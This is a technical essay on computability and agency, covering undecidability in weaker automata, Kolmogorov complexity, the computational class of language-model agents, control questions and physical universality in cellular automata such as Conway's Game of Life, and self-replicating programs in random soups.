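### Undecidable questions about weaker machines

Azadi's Lemma 1 wrongly treats questions about systems weaker than a Turing machine as decidable. If the lemma were true, an undecidable question about a system's behaviour would be a sign that the system was universal. Two standard kinds of machine are counterexamples to the lemma.

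A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack. It can add a symbol to the top of the stack or remove the top one, but it cannot read the symbols below. A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can use only the stretch of tape its input occupies. Neither is Turing complete. Yet no algorithm can decide, for every pushdown automaton that may have several possible moves at a step, whether it accepts every string of symbols.

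No algorithm can tell, for every linear bounded automaton, whether it accepts any string. For any Turing machine M and input w, we can build a linear bounded automaton that accepts a string exactly when the string is a full record of M's run on w, from its first step until it halts. Checking a record only requires comparing each entry with the one before it, so the automaton never needs more tape than the record takes up. The automaton accepts some string if and only if M halts on w, so an algorithm that could tell whether a linear bounded automaton accepts anything would solve the halting problem.

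One might try to rescue the lemma by restricting it to the question of whether a system started in one given configuration will ever reach another. That question is decidable for both kinds of automaton. A linear bounded automaton with q states and k symbols on n squares of tape has at most q × n × kⁿ configurations, so if it has not stopped after that many steps, it never will.

The restricted lemma is also false. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some undecidable problems are strictly easier than the halting problem, meaning that a device that always answered them correctly would still not enable anyone to solve the halting problem. For each problem they constructed, one can build a Turing machine that halts on exactly those inputs for which the answer is yes. Whether this machine halts on a given input is therefore undecidable, but the machine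 is not universal. If it could imitate every other machine, knowing when it halts would be enough to solve the halting problem.

So the inference from undecidability to universality fails, as does Theorem 2's inference from autonomy to undecidability.

### Complexity and unpredictability

Azadi's Definition 3 asks that the complexity of a system's output, given its input, grow with the system's running time. The relevant measure is Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of y given x, written K(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it is given x. If a system runs a fixed program p that turns x into y, then p is itself one way of producing y from x, and so

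K(y | x) ≤ |p| + c,

where |p| is the length of p and c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The running time does not appear. A program that takes n as input and prints the first n digits of π runs for longer as n grows, but the complexity of its output given n never exceeds a fixed limit. No system that runs a fixed program can satisfy the definition, and that includes every universal machine.

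A looser reading concerns the system's whole history up to step t, when t is not given in advance. The description must then also specify t, which takes roughly log₂ t more bits, or about 20 bits for a million steps. Kapelko, citing Azadi, says that the complexity of an agent's life trajectory has to grow linearly with time, and a deterministic program running without outside input falls far short of that.

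Complexity can grow linearly if new information keeps coming in from outside. Suppose someone tosses a coin every minute and sets the room to 15 degrees for heads and 25 for tails. The thermostat switches the heater on for heads and off for tails, so the record of its behaviour gains one bit of complexity per minute for as long as the tossing continues. That record is as complex as Kapelko requires, but the added complexity comes from the coin, and the thermostat is as simple as before.

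Behind these definitions is the more intuitive thought that a thing whose behaviour we can predict is a mere mechanism. Kapelko presents this as a paradox in which an ideal agent would lose its freedom, because an ideal optimiser always acts rationally and therefore predictably, and what is predictable is computable. Kapelko answers that an agent is its accumulated experience as well as its source code, so an observer who knew only how it optimises could not predict it.

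That observation about prediction is sensible, but it isn't a reason to think that agents are uncomputable. A Turing machine's tape after a thousand steps is always computable, because one can run the machine for a thousand steps and look. The undecidable questions are about what a machine will eventually do, with no time limit. They don't arise for an agent that will exist for a limited time, though one may have to wait to find out what it does.

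Unpredictability also doesn't seem to go with having a goal. Knowing what an agent wants often lets us predict behavior that we otherwise couldn't. A commuter who wants to catch the 8:05 is easier to predict than one who is wandering about. If we know that a good chess player can checkmate in one move, we can predict her next move without knowing anything about how her brain works.

Azadi's title appeals to computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome cannot be found much faster than by running it. But Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that irreducibility rules out only predictions that meet the most demanding standards, so an irreducible process may still be predictable.

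### Block's lookup table

A very simple agent, such as a thermostat, does not have to be Turing complete. Neither does an agent that exists for a limited time, however sophisticated it is, because a lookup table could specify everything it does.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this sort in the early 1980s. It holds a conversation by finding everything said so far in an enormous stored list and giving the reply listed there. The same idea applies to any agent whose action depends on what it has observed. Suppose that an agent makes one observation at a time, each with two possible values, and acts after each. After one observation there are 2 possible histories, after two there are 4, and after ten there are 1,024. A table that lists an action for every history of one to ten observations has

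2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046

entries. A device that consults the table will do whatever the agent would have done, in every possible situation, for ten rounds. The device is a finite automaton. It would be one however clever the agent was, and even if the agent's own program used a universal machine to choose each action.

If agency is a matter of behaviour, it can't require Turing completeness, since the table behaves in the same way as the agent. Block thought it obvious that his machine had no intelligence, and concluded that intelligence must depend on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Someone who takes the same view of agency can deny that the table is an agent, but this doesn't support the claim that agents must be Turing complete. The table seems to fall short because it stores every answer separately and works nothing out, and plenty of systems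 that do work things out are not Turing complete either.

The table is also impractical, because it would need about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries for a hundred binary observations. A thermostat that receives "cold" or "warm" at each step can replace such a table with two states, because it only has to react to the latest reading. A good agent finds regularities that let a small mechanism replace a huge table, and how well it does this does not depend directly on Turing completeness.

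### Open-ended agents

Unlimited memory matters more for open-ended agents. A finite automaton's current state determines how it will respond to every possible sequence of later inputs, so an automaton with n states has at most n patterns of response. If two goals count as different only when they would lead to different behaviour in some circumstances, the automaton can have at most n goals.

By this standard no physical system is open-ended or Turing complete, because its memory is finite. It seems fair to idealise in both cases and ask what a system would do if its memory could grow. The question is then whether an open-ended agent with unlimited memory has to be Turing complete.

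Suppose someone sends a robot any number of steps along an endless corridor without landmarks, then calls it home. The robot's goal is to stop exactly where it started. With k states and no other memory, it must sometimes fail. Among any k + 1 distances, at least two leave the robot in the same state when it is called, so it walks the same distance back in both cases and is wrong in at least one. With a counter that can hold any number, the robot succeeds every time by adding one for each step out and subtracting one for each step back. A finite automaton with one such counter is still not Turing complete, although one with two is.

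The robot can take up infinitely many goals, one for each distance, but they are all of the same kind, so few people would call it open-ended. A defender of Theorem 1 could insist that an open-ended agent must be able to take up any goal a program could pursue. Such an agent would have to be able to run any program, so it would be universal.

The best case for a link between Turing completeness and agency depends on a very strong notion of open-endedness. The usual model of an open-ended agent is a person who sets new goals throughout life. A person with enough paper can follow a universal machine's table, so people are Turing complete in that sense. But someone who learns the violin at 50 and takes up beekeeping at 60 doesn't do so by following such a table, and a creature that couldn't follow one might still be able to acquire new interests.

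### The computational power of AI agents

Software agents built on language models offer a more practical test, since people already set them goals and give them the means to act. A language model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next one. It can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window.

In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) asks what such systems can compute if the context window has a fixed size. A model that always gives the same output for the same window contents is equivalent to a finite automaton, because the window can hold only finitely many different contents. To classify more elaborate designs, Viriyasuthee represents an agent's work as a graph of tasks. Each task has a goal and a response, and the model sees only the current task and a few of its neighbours.

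In one widely used design, an agent can break its current task into a limited number of smaller ones, and when it finishes one of these it returns to the larger task with the result. It cannot rewrite earlier results. An agent planning a journey might start the task of finding a train, and within that the task of checking a date. It always works on the latest unfinished task first, which is how a stack works. Viriyasuthee proves that this design is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, one that never has a choice of moves, and gives as an example ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

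A stack limits what an agent can do. Suppose an agent has to do jobs in three stages, A, B and C, and stage B involves waiting for something else to finish. It would save time to do stage A for every job, then B for every job, then C for every job. The numbers of As, Bs and Cs must then all be equal. A pushdown automaton can match two of these numbers by adding an item to its stack for each A and removing one for each B, but the stack is then empty, so it has no record of how many Cs to do.

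The design becomes Turing complete if the agent can also retrieve its own earlier results by means of labels that never run out. Ordinary document retrieval isn't enough, because the query comes from a window of fixed size and so there are only finitely many possible queries. The extra power also saves time. Take a calculation of N parts in which each part depends on all the earlier ones. An agent that can't look up earlier results has to work them out again whenever it needs them. If S(N) is the number of operations for the last part, then in the simplest case

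S(N) = 1 + S(1) + S(2) + … + S(N − 1) = 2^(N − 1).

For 30 parts this comes to more than 500 million operations. With retrieval the number grows only as N² log N, which for 30 parts is a few thousand, ignoring constant factors.

Viriyasuthee's results apply to an idealised design, and an actual ReAct agent may exceed the limit if one of its tools lets it write to a file and read it back. But an agent within the limit can still look for a train, find that it is full and try another. It is then pursuing a goal despite a disturbance, which doesn't require a universal machine.

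External memory can make even a very limited system universal, and two studies show this for existing language models. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that a short program could read and update, in order to imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. At each step, the program prompted the model with the relevant part of the machine's table and the symbol under the head. The model had to reply with the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, and the program stored the result.

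There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, so Schuurmans had to check only 29 prompts. The model answered all of them correctly. Since no other combinations can occur, this was enough to show that the combined system could run any program, given unlimited memory. Schuurmans had earlier considered imitating Rule 110, but found it less convincing because its starting row has to be infinite.

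The result was fragile. Some other models failed, and Schuurmans had to rewrite every instruction of the form "if this, do one thing, otherwise do another" without the "otherwise", because he could not get reliable answers to them. A system can thus be universal because of 29 correct answers even though its main component is unreliable on a simple conditional.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the separate memory. They added the model's output to the end of a string that could be longer than the model's context window, and moved the window along the string one symbol at a time. The model then behaves like a Lag system, a relative of the tag systems that Cook used for Rule 110. Unlike a tag system, a Lag system has rules that depend on the first few symbols of the string, not just the first, and it deletes only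 one symbol at a time. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the same 15-state machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules, each depending on only two symbols. They found a single set of instructions under which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly.

Most of the rules add one symbol to the string for each one they delete, which keeps its length the same, but a few add two. Those few let the string grow, which makes the system Turing complete. Without them it would be no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, because it could never use more space than it started with. The method is also slow, since the Lag system needs on the order of n³ steps to imitate one rightward move of the Turing machine's head on a tape of n squares, or about a million steps for a tape of 100 squares.

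Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as unaided, and nothing else does choose the symbols, but something has to store the string and move the window along it. The string serves as a Turing machine's tape and the model as its finite table. In an ordinary conversation, with a fixed window and nowhere else to write, the same model is a finite automaton. Its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, are identical in both cases.

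Between the two studies, language models went from stumbling over simple conditionals to applying more than two thousand rules from a single prompt, and they have since become much better at long practical tasks. With a fixed window, they remained finite automata throughout. These results suggest, although this is not a finding of either study, that agents can become more capable without changing computational class. The classes are too coarse to reflect such gains. For example, a thermostat with two states belongs to the same class as a language model whose 4,096-token window can be filled in more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ ways, given a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

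## Computing and controlling in Conway's Game of Life

A system's computational class also does not determine what the system can do to its surroundings. The Game of Life is useful for studying this because a computer in Life and everything around it are patterns of the same cells and follow the same rule. A pattern in Life can affect its surroundings only through its own cells, whereas a thermostat needs someone to connect a heater to it.

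### Computers made of gliders

Most machinery in Life uses gliders, which are patterns of five live cells that reappear after four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Larger patterns called guns send out gliders at regular intervals. A stream of gliders can carry data, with a glider standing for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet in the right way destroy each other, so a gun can work as a NOT gate. When its stream crosses an input stream, its gliders get through only where the input has gaps. Other logic gates use similar collisions, and enough gates make a computer. Paul Rendell published a universal Turing machine in Life in 2011, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined one that plays chess.

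*What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (Salo and Törmä, 2022) describes a counter made of a gun and a row of patterns called quadri-snarks. Each quadri-snark sends out one glider for every four it receives. The gun fires every 48 steps, so the first quadri-snark fires every 192 steps, the second every 768, and the tenth about every 50 million.

Life can also simulate any two-dimensional cellular automaton, including itself, by using a large block of cells for each simulated cell. A computer in Life could run any agent that someone can write as a program. But according to Salo and Törmä, every known way to run an unbounded computation in Life requires the rest of the grid to be empty, or at least not to interfere.

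### The control question

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asked whether a pattern in Life could take control of surroundings that are not empty. In the example, a grid has 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells, and a designer chooses the contents of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in one corner, which is one part in 10²⁰ of the grid. Every other cell starts live or dead at random, and the designer has to choose without seeing those cells. Flint's control question is whether some choice would make the whole grid look like a giant smiley face after a large number of steps.

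Flint asks only for an approximate picture, because most exact pictures cannot be produced by arranging the corner. The grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible pictures, but the corner has only 2^(10⁴⁰) possible arrangements, and with given surroundings each arrangement leads to just one picture.

No pattern could succeed in all possible surroundings. In a reply to Flint, Richard Kennaway pointed out that the opposite corner might happen to contain the same pattern turned through 180 degrees, with nothing in between. The grid would then look the same upside down. Life's rule preserves this symmetry, so the grid could never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Charlie Steiner added that the surroundings might contain a rival pattern for drawing a frown. Flint therefore changed the question to whether a pattern could succeed in nearly all cases, such as 99% of random surroundings.

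A computer in the corner could work out a plan for drawing the face, but that alone would not change the rest of the grid. The pattern also needs sensors, which are hard to make in Life. The obvious way to find out what lies ahead is to send something into it, but a collision with an unexpected object tends to create more mess.

The pattern also has to move or grow. Nothing in Life can pick up a large machine and carry it. Flint notes that the machine would therefore have to rebuild itself in each new place. It would have to do this while sensing, calculating and acting.

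Most constructions in Life are extremely sensitive to disturbance, and removing a single live cell from a computer will usually make it fail. Some tiny patterns can repair themselves. A block, a 2 by 2 square of live cells, can lose any one cell and regain it at the next step, because the empty cell then has exactly three live neighbours. But if a stray live cell appears directly beside one of the block's cells, the whole block disappears within four steps.

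Another reply was about speed. A glider crosses empty space as fast as anything in Life can, so a pattern cannot detect an approaching glider and then build a barrier in front of it. Flint answered that signals in our brains travel far more slowly than light, yet we learn about our surroundings from light and act on what we learn. That seems right, but it means the pattern must survive most impacts, since it can't prevent them.

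### What a random grid contains

Rivals like Steiner's would make the designer's task much harder. Oscar Cunningham, who knows the work of Life hobbyists well, estimated how complicated a pattern a random field is likely to contain. Take one particular pattern of n cells, live and dead, and a random field of A cells. Ignoring the edges, the pattern could appear in A different positions, and the chance that all n cells match in any one of them is 1/2ⁿ. The expected number of copies is therefore

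A / 2ⁿ,

which is at least one if n is no more than log₂ A.

Cunningham used a field of 10¹²⁰ cells. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 399, so the field should contain almost any pattern that fits in a 20 by 20 box. The limit is quite sharp. A given 19 by 19 pattern should appear about 200 billion times, while a given 21 by 21 pattern has less than a one in five trillion chance of appearing at all. The grid described above has only 10⁶⁰ cells, so the same formula gives 199 cells, or a 14 by 14 box.

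That is almost certainly too small for an intelligent rival. Flint instead started from the size of the pattern, supposing that an intelligent one would fit into a billion cells. A random grid would then need about 2^(1,000,000,000) cells, a number with some 300 million digits, to be likely to contain one by chance. Cunningham agreed, but added that the pattern would also need a wide border to protect it from its surroundings.

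If a suitably protected agent is possible in Life at all, an infinite random grid almost certainly contains one from the start, along with every other finite pattern. The emergence claim is then true of such a grid, but unhelpful. A grid of 10⁶⁰ cells is too small to expect such an agent by chance. However, the estimate covers only patterns that appear fully formed, not those that develop gradually from simpler ones, as unplanned replicators have in some other artificial worlds.

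### Clearing the debris

A random field in Life soon settles into what hobbyists call ash, scattered small patterns that stay still or repeat. The corner pattern would have to clear this ash before it could draw anything. In May 2021 Cunningham wrote that nobody knew how to do this or had shown it to be impossible.

He had tried firing gliders slowly at a field of ash along 20 adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it created and the gliders would clear a path. Another participant, who had tried much the same thing with guns, said both attempts produced a "stalagmite of ash".

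Ash can also contain hidden dangers. A gun that forms by chance is usually destroyed by the chaos it causes, or keeps firing into an eater, a pattern that absorbs gliders undamaged. A cleaning machine that removes the eater exposes itself to the gun's stream of gliders.

Dave Greene, who has co-written a book on Life, later replied to Flint that hobbyists had made significant progress, pointing to experiments from October 2021. He thought a mechanism for clearing space now looked much more likely to exist, although nobody had fully proved the technology. He wrote that it would work very slowly and would not be foolproof, but might succeed more than 99% of the time.

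A cleaner that copies itself could tolerate many failures. Suppose each machine starts building two copies in the space it has cleared, and 60% of the copies work. Each machine then leaves 1.2 working copies on average, so their number grows until they run out of room. This works only if failed copies don't create more debris than the working machines can clear.

A perfect wall would help even more, because the machine could seal off each area after clearing it. Whether Life allows one was an open question when Salo and Törmä wrote in 2022. They asked whether Life is sensitive to initial conditions, which roughly means that a change far away can always eventually affect what happens here. If Life is not sensitive, some finite patterns determine the entire future of the cells at their centre, whatever surrounds them, and so would act as perfect walls around those cells. Salo and Törmä also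 say they can prove essentially nothing about how random starting grids develop, so the case for a cleaner has to rest on experiments.

### Would the pattern have to be intelligent?

Flint suggested that building an AI in the corner might succeed. He then proposed the AI hypothesis, which holds that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through recognisably AI-like perception, cognition and action. An exploding star also affects a large region, so he restricts the hypothesis to patterns that could arrange their surroundings into any simple shape, such as a smiley face.

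A commenter called itaibn0 objected that a fixed strategy might be enough. A random field is statistically the same everywhere and should settle into the same kinds of debris throughout, so a method that clears one part should clear the rest. Finding that method may take great intelligence, but the designer can do it in advance and build the method into the starting pattern in the corner. Itaibn0 distinguishes the intelligence needed to design a thing from the intelligence the thing shows in new situations, and thinks the control question requires a lot of design intelligence but little of the other kind.

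Another commenter, Gurkenglas, sketched a strategy of this kind. The machine stays behind walls until the random cells have settled, floods the grid with gliders to break up the debris, and waits again. After many rounds, only a few common kinds of debris should remain, and the machine can recognise and dismantle each kind before drawing the face. Gurkenglas compared this to the programmed responses of an opponent in a computer game. The sketch assumes that walls are possible, and Cunningham doubted that recognising debris would be so easy.

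Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that could rearrange the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. If an unintelligent pattern could do the equivalent in Life, he would want to know what makes the two worlds different. If simple machines could do it in our universe too, he would rather study them than AI, because he is interested in intelligence for its power to shape the future. Itaibn0 answered that our universe is even only at the largest scales. At smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable for dealing with that variety. A random grid in Life has small debris and large-scale uniformity, with very little in between.

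Itaibn0's argument seems stronger, at least for a grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, where clever opponents are very unlikely according to Cunningham's estimate. But the fixed strategy might produce an agent. If a machine recognises several kinds of debris, deals with each appropriately and tries again when it fails, it has a goal, takes in information and copes with disturbances. It meets the working definition as well as a thermostat does, although it is not open-ended, because it can never take up another goal. A machine that fired the same sequence of gliders whatever lay ahead would have a much weaker claim to being an agent.

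Flint also uses "AI-like" very broadly. Richard Ngo objected that trees and bacteria carry out tasks in a messy world too, and that only some things that do so are intelligent. Flint accepted that trees and bacteria start small and grow in influence, and said he had almost called his idea the life hypothesis. This broad meaning makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it also lets a pattern satisfy the hypothesis without doing anything we would ordinarily call thinking.

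### Preparing a state and carrying out a transformation

Flint's designer controls a small corner and knows nothing about the rest of the grid. Janzing (2010), in *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, considered the opposite case, in which the designer controls everything except a small region. His example is a physicist who uses a laser to change the state of a few ions. The laser and the computer that runs it are physical objects too, so one can treat the whole experiment as a single system under one set of laws. Setting up the apparatus then means putting the ions' surroundings into a state that will, under those laws, change the ions as the physicist intends.

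Janzing defined several levels of control for a cellular automaton. Let F(e, c, t) be what a finite region contains after t steps if it starts with contents c and the cells outside it start in arrangement e.

1. **Conditional state preparation:** for any starting contents c and any target d, there are an e and a t such that F(e, c, t) = d.
2. **Unconditional state preparation:** for any target d, there are an e and a t such that F(e, c, t) = d for every c.
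3. **Physical universality:** for any one-to-one transformation π of the region's possible contents, there are an e and a t such that F(e, c, t) = π(c) for every c.

With conditional preparation, the designer may need to know what a region contains before arranging its surroundings. Janzing thought the unconditional version better, because finding out what a region contains is a physical process, which the automaton ought to be able to carry out. Physical universality is even more demanding. For example, one possible transformation of a two-cell region swaps the cells' contents. The surroundings must produce the swap whatever the two cells contain, so the result must depend on their original contents.

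A simple automaton passes the test of unconditional preparation. At each step, every cell in a row takes the value its left-hand neighbour had, so the whole row shifts one place to the right. If someone wants cells 1, 2 and 3 to contain 101, they write 101 in cells −2, −1 and 0 and wait three steps. By then, the old contents of cells 1, 2 and 3 have moved out of the region. The same method works for any finite region and any target.

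The shift can't compute anything, because each value moves unchanged and never interacts with another. It also isn't physically universal, because it can't turn a 1 in a given cell into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. At step zero the cell still has its own value, and from then on it has a value that started in another cell and doesn't depend on the original one. An automaton can therefore reach any target state without being Turing complete.

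### Patterns that nobody can build

Life has the opposite combination. Janzing's definitions assume a reversible automaton, meaning every arrangement has exactly one predecessor, and Life is not reversible. Suppose two grids are identical except in one 5 by 5 square, where the first has only dead cells and the second has a single live cell in the middle. The live cell dies at the first step and is too isolated to affect any other cell, so the two grids are identical from then on, whatever surrounds the square.

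No surroundings could therefore swap these two contents, turning the empty square into the one with a live cell and vice versa, because nothing has changed after zero steps and both cases give the same result after one or more. So Life is not physically universal. Janzing (2018), in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, credits Luke Schaeffer with the general observation that every physically universal automaton must be reversible.

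Life also fails the weaker tests. Mathematicians have known since 1971 that some patterns in Life have no predecessor, so they can exist only at the start. Salo and Törmä found a more surprising pattern, which can last forever but cannot be built. It comes from a repeating design they named *kynnös*, Finnish for "that which is tilled".

The crucial part is a patch of 584 cells, a rectangle of 22 by 28 with eight cells missing at each corner. If this patch is present at any step, it must have been in the same place one step earlier, and therefore at every step back to the start. Salo and Törmä checked the one-step claim by computer. For each cell in the patch, a program can test whether any possible previous step could have had a different value there. If no cell could have differed, the patch must already have been in place.

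Cunningham showed that the smallest stable pattern containing the patch has 306 live cells. A well-aimed glider can destroy the patch, and nothing can put it back. Conway had asked whether there is a stable pattern whose only predecessor is itself, apart from some fading junk nearby. Salo and Törmä answered one version of his question in 2022. They proved that the patch must already have been there, but not that every live cell of the stable pattern must, and they left the stronger versions open.

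Even conditional state preparation is therefore impossible in Life, although Life can run any program. If a region the shape of the stable patch starts with anything else in it, no arrangement of its surroundings, even one containing a computer, will ever produce the patch there.

This doesn't rule out drawing a smiley face, which doesn't need the patch. Cunningham's formula implies that a random field would need about 10¹⁷⁶ cells for us to expect a single copy of the patch, so a random grid of 10⁶⁰ cells almost certainly has none and will never have one.

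The patch can still serve as a seal. A ring of overlapping copies at least 22 cells thick can enclose a computer. The ring does not protect the computer, since a glider can break it. But if the ring is intact at the end, it must have been intact all along, and nothing can have interfered with the computation inside. Salo and Törmä use this to prove results about computations that hold even if an adversary fills the rest of the grid.

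In the September 2026 preprint *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu extend these limits to pairs of patterns. They describe a pattern of 3,959 cells that can exist after any number of steps, given the right starting grid, and so can a copy rotated by 90 degrees. But no grid that can arise after arbitrarily many steps contains both, however far apart they are.

The proof works backwards in time. If the pattern is present now, it was also present two steps ago. It contains part of a strip three cells wide, which must have been longer in the past, by four cells at each end for every four steps back. For the pattern to be present after 1,000 steps, the starting grid must have contained a strip at least 2,044 cells long. The turned copy requires a similar strip at right angles to the first. Far enough back, the two strips would have to cross, and however they cross, at least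 one of the cells they share would have to be both alive and dead.

The preprint also gives a limit for finite times. After 4m steps, the two patterns cannot both be present if they are at most 4m + 20 cells apart horizontally and vertically. For example, the limit after 4,000 steps is 4,020 cells in each direction. Two parts of the proof rely on computer checks, which Gan and colleagues ran using two methods on the same input data. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in developing the proof.

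The result applies to control as well as prediction. A controller's targets may each be possible but impossible together, even if it has unlimited time and can place them as far apart as it likes. A controller couldn't build either of these patterns from scratch, because both contain copies of the *kynnös* patch, but even someone who chose the whole starting grid couldn't make both last.

### Automata in which any machine can come apart

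Janzing left open whether physically universal automata exist, and Schaeffer constructed a two-dimensional one in 2014. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) describes the particles in Schaeffer's automaton as moving in the four diagonal directions. When two particles meet head-on, any others in the same cell turn back.

Salo and Törmä then built a version in one dimension. Its four kinds of particle move right or left at one or two cells per step. Each cell can hold at most one particle of each kind, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible states. After each move, if the two fast particles are in the same cell, any slow particle there reverses direction. If the two slow particles are in the same cell, any fast particle there reverses direction.

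These collisions can record information. Suppose a fast particle moving right may or may not arrive in a cell. The designer sends a fast particle moving left and a slow particle moving right to meet it there. The slow particle turns back if the unknown particle is present and carries on otherwise, so its direction records whether the unknown particle was there.

Salo and Törmä use such collisions to carry out any transformation of any finite region. The particles in the region first scatter outwards, because any finite group of particles in an otherwise empty row soon stops colliding. Helper particles steer them into a formation, and further collisions compute the transformation one logic gate at a time. More helper particles then send the results back towards the region on paths that make them collide and form the required contents. Because the automaton is reversible, the designer can find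 these paths by running it backwards from the required contents. The time grows only polynomially with the size of the region and the number of logic gates.

Nothing in such a world is permanently safe from being taken apart. The machine that dismantles a region is also a pattern of particles, and Salo and Törmä point out that a larger machine can dismantle it and reassemble it in any way.

Janzing proved that in a physically universal automaton no finite machine can keep a region in a chosen state forever, whatever the surrounding cells contain. Suppose a machine could do so from step t onwards. By physical universality, some arrangement of the other cells would swap the machine and its region with the contents of an equally large area more than t cells away. Information moves at most one cell per step, so the swap would finish after step t. The region would then contain whatever had been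 in the distant area, which could be anything, contradicting the supposition. A perfect wall, which may or may not exist in Life, is therefore impossible in these automata. An agent in one of them could still cope with a range of disturbances, which is all the working definition requires.

The surroundings also have to be right in detail, because a designer cannot carry out every transformation by fixing only the rough proportions of each symbol in large areas around the region. Janzing asked whether this would be enough because physicists control single atoms by moving large instruments with unsteady hands. If the designer shifts everything in those areas by one cell, the proportions hardly change. If proportions were enough, the shifted arrangement would therefore do the same job in the same place. But the automaton's rule is the same everywhere, so the shifted arrangement does its job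 one cell further along. An arrangement meant to flip one cell and leave the next alone would then have to both flip that next cell and leave it alone, which is impossible.

Physical universality is a more direct power over the world than Turing completeness, but neither determines a system's goal, so physical universality does not make an automaton an agent.

Turing completeness does not imply a positive answer to Flint's control question either. Paul Christiano, replying to Flint, pointed out that in a reversible world nobody can succeed at such a task on average. In a reversible automaton, different starting grids always lead to different later grids. With two states per cell and the corner fixed, Flint's grid has 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) possible starts. Only about 2^(0.47 × 10⁶⁰) pictures match the smiley face in at least 90% of cells, so almost all starts must end in some other picture.

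The designer in Janzing's problem avoids this difficulty because the unknown region is small and its surroundings are known, so the disorder can move out into them. In Flint's problem, almost the whole grid is disordered and there is nowhere to put the disorder. In a reversible world, a controller would therefore need surroundings that start out partly empty or orderly. In Life, however, different pasts can lead to the same present, so a machine might be able to clear the debris without moving it elsewhere.

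## Experiments in which programs copy themselves or seem to pursue goals

Cunningham's estimate for a random grid in Life covers only patterns that are complete at the start. The emergence claim is more likely to be true if something simple can appear by chance and then develop. Self-copying programs are the obvious candidates, because copies that vary can evolve. Researchers have looked for such programs by filling a computer's memory with random programs and letting them run on one another.

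### A soup of random programs

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google. They used BFF, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainfuck. A BFF program is a string of 64 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. Ten of these values are instructions, and the computer skips the rest. The instructions move two heads along the string, add 1 to or subtract 1 from the byte at one head, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and repeat a stretch of program. Instructions and data share one string, so a program can rewrite itself as it runs.

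The pool, or "soup", holds 131,072 of these programs, and all their bytes start out random. A random program contains only two or three instructions on average. The computer picks two programs, joins them end to end and runs the 128 bytes as a single program, with a limit on the number of steps in case it loops forever. It then cuts the result in half and puts both halves back. Nothing in the set-up rewards a program for anything. But suppose a program S happens to copy itself over its partner F, whatever F contains:

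S + F → S + S.

There are now two copies of S, and each can do the same to its next partner. If the number doubled every round, one copier would fill the soup in 17 rounds.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected these takeovers by compressing the soup. Their measure, high-order entropy, is

H − C / n,

where H is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes in bits, C is the size of the compressed soup in bits, and n is the number of bytes. In a random soup H is close to 8 and compression saves nothing, so the measure is close to 0. If the soup consists of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, H is 6 and the compressed soup is tiny, so the measure is close to 6.

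Replicators took over within 16,000 epochs (rounds in which every program interacts once) in about 40% of runs. In the standard runs, a few bytes also changed at random in every epoch. Replicators still arose when the researchers switched these mutations off, so they concluded that the programs' interactions and self-modification were enough to produce them. Replicators also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a real microprocessor.

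### A universal language without replicators

In the same paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested SUBLEQ, a one-instruction language that is Turing complete when given unlimited memory. Each instruction consists of three numbers, a, b and c. The computer subtracts the number stored at address a from the number stored at address b, and if the result is zero or less, it jumps to the instruction at c. The researchers wrote a self-copying SUBLEQ program by hand, but none arose in their soups.

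The likely reason is length. To copy a number from address X to address Y, with the help of a spare address Z that contains 0, a SUBLEQ program has to do this:

1. Subtract Y from itself, which leaves 0 at Y.
2. Subtract X from Z, which leaves −X at Z.
3. Subtract Z from Y, which leaves X at Y.
4. Subtract Z from itself, which clears Z for the next copy.

These four instructions take up twelve numbers and copy only one. A program that listed such steps one after another could never copy all of itself, because each number it copied would add twelve more to copy. It needs a loop, and because SUBLEQ has no heads to move, the loop must rewrite the addresses inside its own instructions on every pass. X occurs once in the four steps and Y three times, so updating them takes four more instructions. The total is eight instructions, or 24 numbers, before counting any constants the program has to store.

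The handwritten SUBLEQ replicator was 60 bytes long, while Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, mention a four-byte copying program in one variant of BFF. They also found that about one in 29 million random BFF programs copies itself. That is roughly 1 in 2²⁵, close to the chance of getting three particular bytes right. If all 60 bytes of the SUBLEQ program had to be right, the chance would be 1 in 2⁴⁸⁰. This exaggerates the difficulty, since other SUBLEQ programs would work too and some may be shorter. But the gap is so large that even a much bigger soup might contain no replicator, and selection can't help until something has begun to copy itself.

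The null result for SUBLEQ counts against the idea that universality produces replicators, though it can't show that SUBLEQ replicators never arise. BFF and SUBLEQ are both universal if they have enough memory, but they differ in how long a self-copying program has to be. Universality played no part in the BFF soup either, because each pair of programs had only 128 bytes and a limited number of steps, which made it a finite automaton.

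### Finding a replicator and spreading it

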